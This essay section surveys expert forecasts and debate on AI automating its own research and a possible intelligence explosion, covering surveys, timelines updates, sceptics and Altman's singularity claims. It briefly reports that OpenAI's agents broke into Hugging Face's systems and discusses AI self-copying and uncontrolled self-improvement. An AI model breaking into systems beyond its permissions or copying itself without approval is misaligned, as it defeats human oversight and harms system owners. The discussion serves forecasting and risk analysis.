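More recent studies directly address AI that does AI research. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines better software with more hardware. The median estimate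 was 20 percent among the specialists and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

Both groups then gave forecasts on the assumption that AI had become better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the specialists' hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. The groups still disagreed about the consequences. The superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, a chance below 0.5 percent, while the specialists gave each more than 18 percent. The gap remained even on the assumption of a tenfold acceleration.

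The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this pilot to illustrate how experts disagree about research automation. But the figures come from 18 people, and METR calls them only suggestive.

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. The most common reason was a shortage of compute.

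Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. Academics remembered decades of unfulfilled promises, and sceptics noted that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. One PhD student described the opposite pressure in academia, saying that people who raise the idea risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

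Some of the predictions from these interviews have held up well. Many participants expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and much of METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic now comes from models that the public can't use. Several wanted to track the length of tasks that AI could complete, which they put at one or two hours at the time. By 2026, METR had measured a length of at least 16 hours.

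Experts can also be too cautious about the near future. In a survey that ended in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is rough.

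Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't yet show whose predictions about an intelligence explosion to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that had been resolved by mid-2025. Similarly, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about AI in 2025 as people who expected it later. The two groups disagree mainly about what will follow from progress they both predict.

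### Two forecasts and how they changed

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that a "software-only singularity" is feasible. By this he meant that AI could improve software enough to raise effective compute more than 500-fold above the existing trend, which equals about five years of algorithmic progress.

In a rough calculation, Greenblatt assumed that algorithms were becoming about 3.5 times as efficient each year, while compute grew fourfold and effective human labour 1.6-fold. He guessed weights of 60 percent for labour and 40 percent for compute in research. Once a mistake in the original arithmetic is corrected, these numbers give returns of 0.9 when only labour grows, just below the threshold of 1. If algorithms became four times as efficient each year, the result would be 0.99.

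However, this leaves out gains in capability. Greenblatt came to think that each doubling of efficiency was more likely to quadruple the useful labour, which would double the returns to 1.8. His forecast therefore depends heavily on how efficiency converts into useful labour.

The AI Futures Project has published a series of dated forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier.

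The November update was a much larger change. All of its authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

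Their methods produced dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues got the earliest date by running their existing model many times and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic. Several other methods extend trends in Anthropic's figures. An error in the data about this one company could therefore affect most of the methods, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

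Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible mistakes, and could not firmly establish why their earlier model had been wrong. They also want AI companies to pause or slow down. If governments or companies respond to the forecast by slowing AI development, the predicted AI may not arrive in 2027 even if the forecast was sound.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious and give no overall probability of an explosion, but they think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

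### The sceptics

Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis is philosophical, but Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, bases his scepticism on experience of AI research. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), he wrote that companies treat public benchmarks as targets and pay for new training data that closely resembles the test questions. A steep rise in scores therefore exaggerates how quickly AI is improving in general.

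Lambert also described research as messy and dependent on intuition. While developing the model Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of examples about following instructions unexpectedly made the model better at mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find that researchers could not have reached by steadily improving a score. He expected AI to make research easier and faster, but thought an autonomous take-off unlikely for at least a few years.

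Later results support part of this. AI agents did poorly in 2026 when they had to invent a training method or design an open-ended study. Lambert also predicted that AI would not be intelligent enough to cause "seismic shifts" in particular fields, but Klainerman, himself a sceptic, writes that the AI results released in October 2026 shook the mathematical community to its core. Lambert's expectation that progress would not obviously accelerate also looks weaker now that METR has estimated a doubling at Anthropic.

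The economist John Quiggin compares superhuman AI with fusion power, which always seems to be 20 years away. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) mostly reprints his 2005 review of a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In that review, he argued that rapid progress in computing had hardly changed the rest of life, noting that the book took six weeks to reach him from America, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

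In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom note that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. But in the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Quiggin's observation that progress has been slow outside computing is a good reason to doubt that AI would transform everything at once, as Kurzweil expected. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could speed up its own development, because that happens within computing, where Quiggin agrees that progress has been fast.

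Klainerman compares self-sustaining AI improvement to the synthesis of life, a problem still unsolved after 70 years of work. He notes that chemical reactions that work in isolation can fail together. In one experiment on making lipids, the fatty molecules in cell membranes, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. He thinks self-sustaining AI improvement faces a similar problem.

He also asks what score an AI could maximize to discover calculus or general relativity. Great discoveries change the framework scientists work in, whereas AI systems are trained to do well at objectives people supply. He therefore expects people to remain responsible for major improvements in AI that need new ideas.

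The argument about scores is not very convincing. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced the people who discovered calculus. This shows that a simple selection process can lead to new concepts, though it took billions of years and so doesn't show that AI could do the same quickly. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that AI is sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

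### What Altman meant by the singularity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known claim that the singularity has already arrived. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast released in July 2026, adding that he had waited for it his whole life. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself, but it quotes no definition of the singularity or test for it.

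Altman (2025) had described a gradual change a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", but expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. His examples were AI agents doing intellectual work in 2025, systems with new insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. Fortune (2025) noted that he did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 suggests that he didn't mean it in July 2026 either.

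Sam Altman's July remarks came days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports an expert's view that the break-in does not prove his claim, because the agents neither copied nor improved themselves. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) rejects the claim because AI can't yet learn as it runs or make itself more intelligent. This objection applies better to a single model in use than to an AI company, where today's models help build their successors.

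By December, Altman was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which suggests that he uses the word loosely. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also called for limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Altman said he was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" without anything going wrong, and that things we can't understand may be harder to control.

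Altman runs OpenAI, which needs a great deal of investment, and talk of a historic threshold can help attract it. A call for limits could work against that interest, since limits would restrict OpenAI too, but rules can also protect a leading company from competitors. Altman has access to evidence that outsiders lack, but his position gives them a reason to ask for that evidence before relying on his judgement.

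### Understanding, control and copying

Most of these questions and forecasts are about improvement, but the 2023 AI Impacts survey also included a question about comprehension. Only 20 percent of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

One group in the survey gave a median probability of 5 percent that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10 percent that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Neither figure is precise enough to treat as a measurement of the risk.

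Hardly any questions concern self-replication. Field and colleagues quote a consensus statement from Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval. Because this is a rule rather than a forecast, it doesn't show whether its supporters think self-copying or self-improvement is more likely.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't fill this gap. Someone who thinks runaway improvement is nearly impossible may still expect a small AI model to spread through poorly protected devices, because copying needs no new scientific ideas. Zhou and Freeman's forecast for small models, one of the few predictions about copying that give a date, is based on test results rather than a survey of experts.
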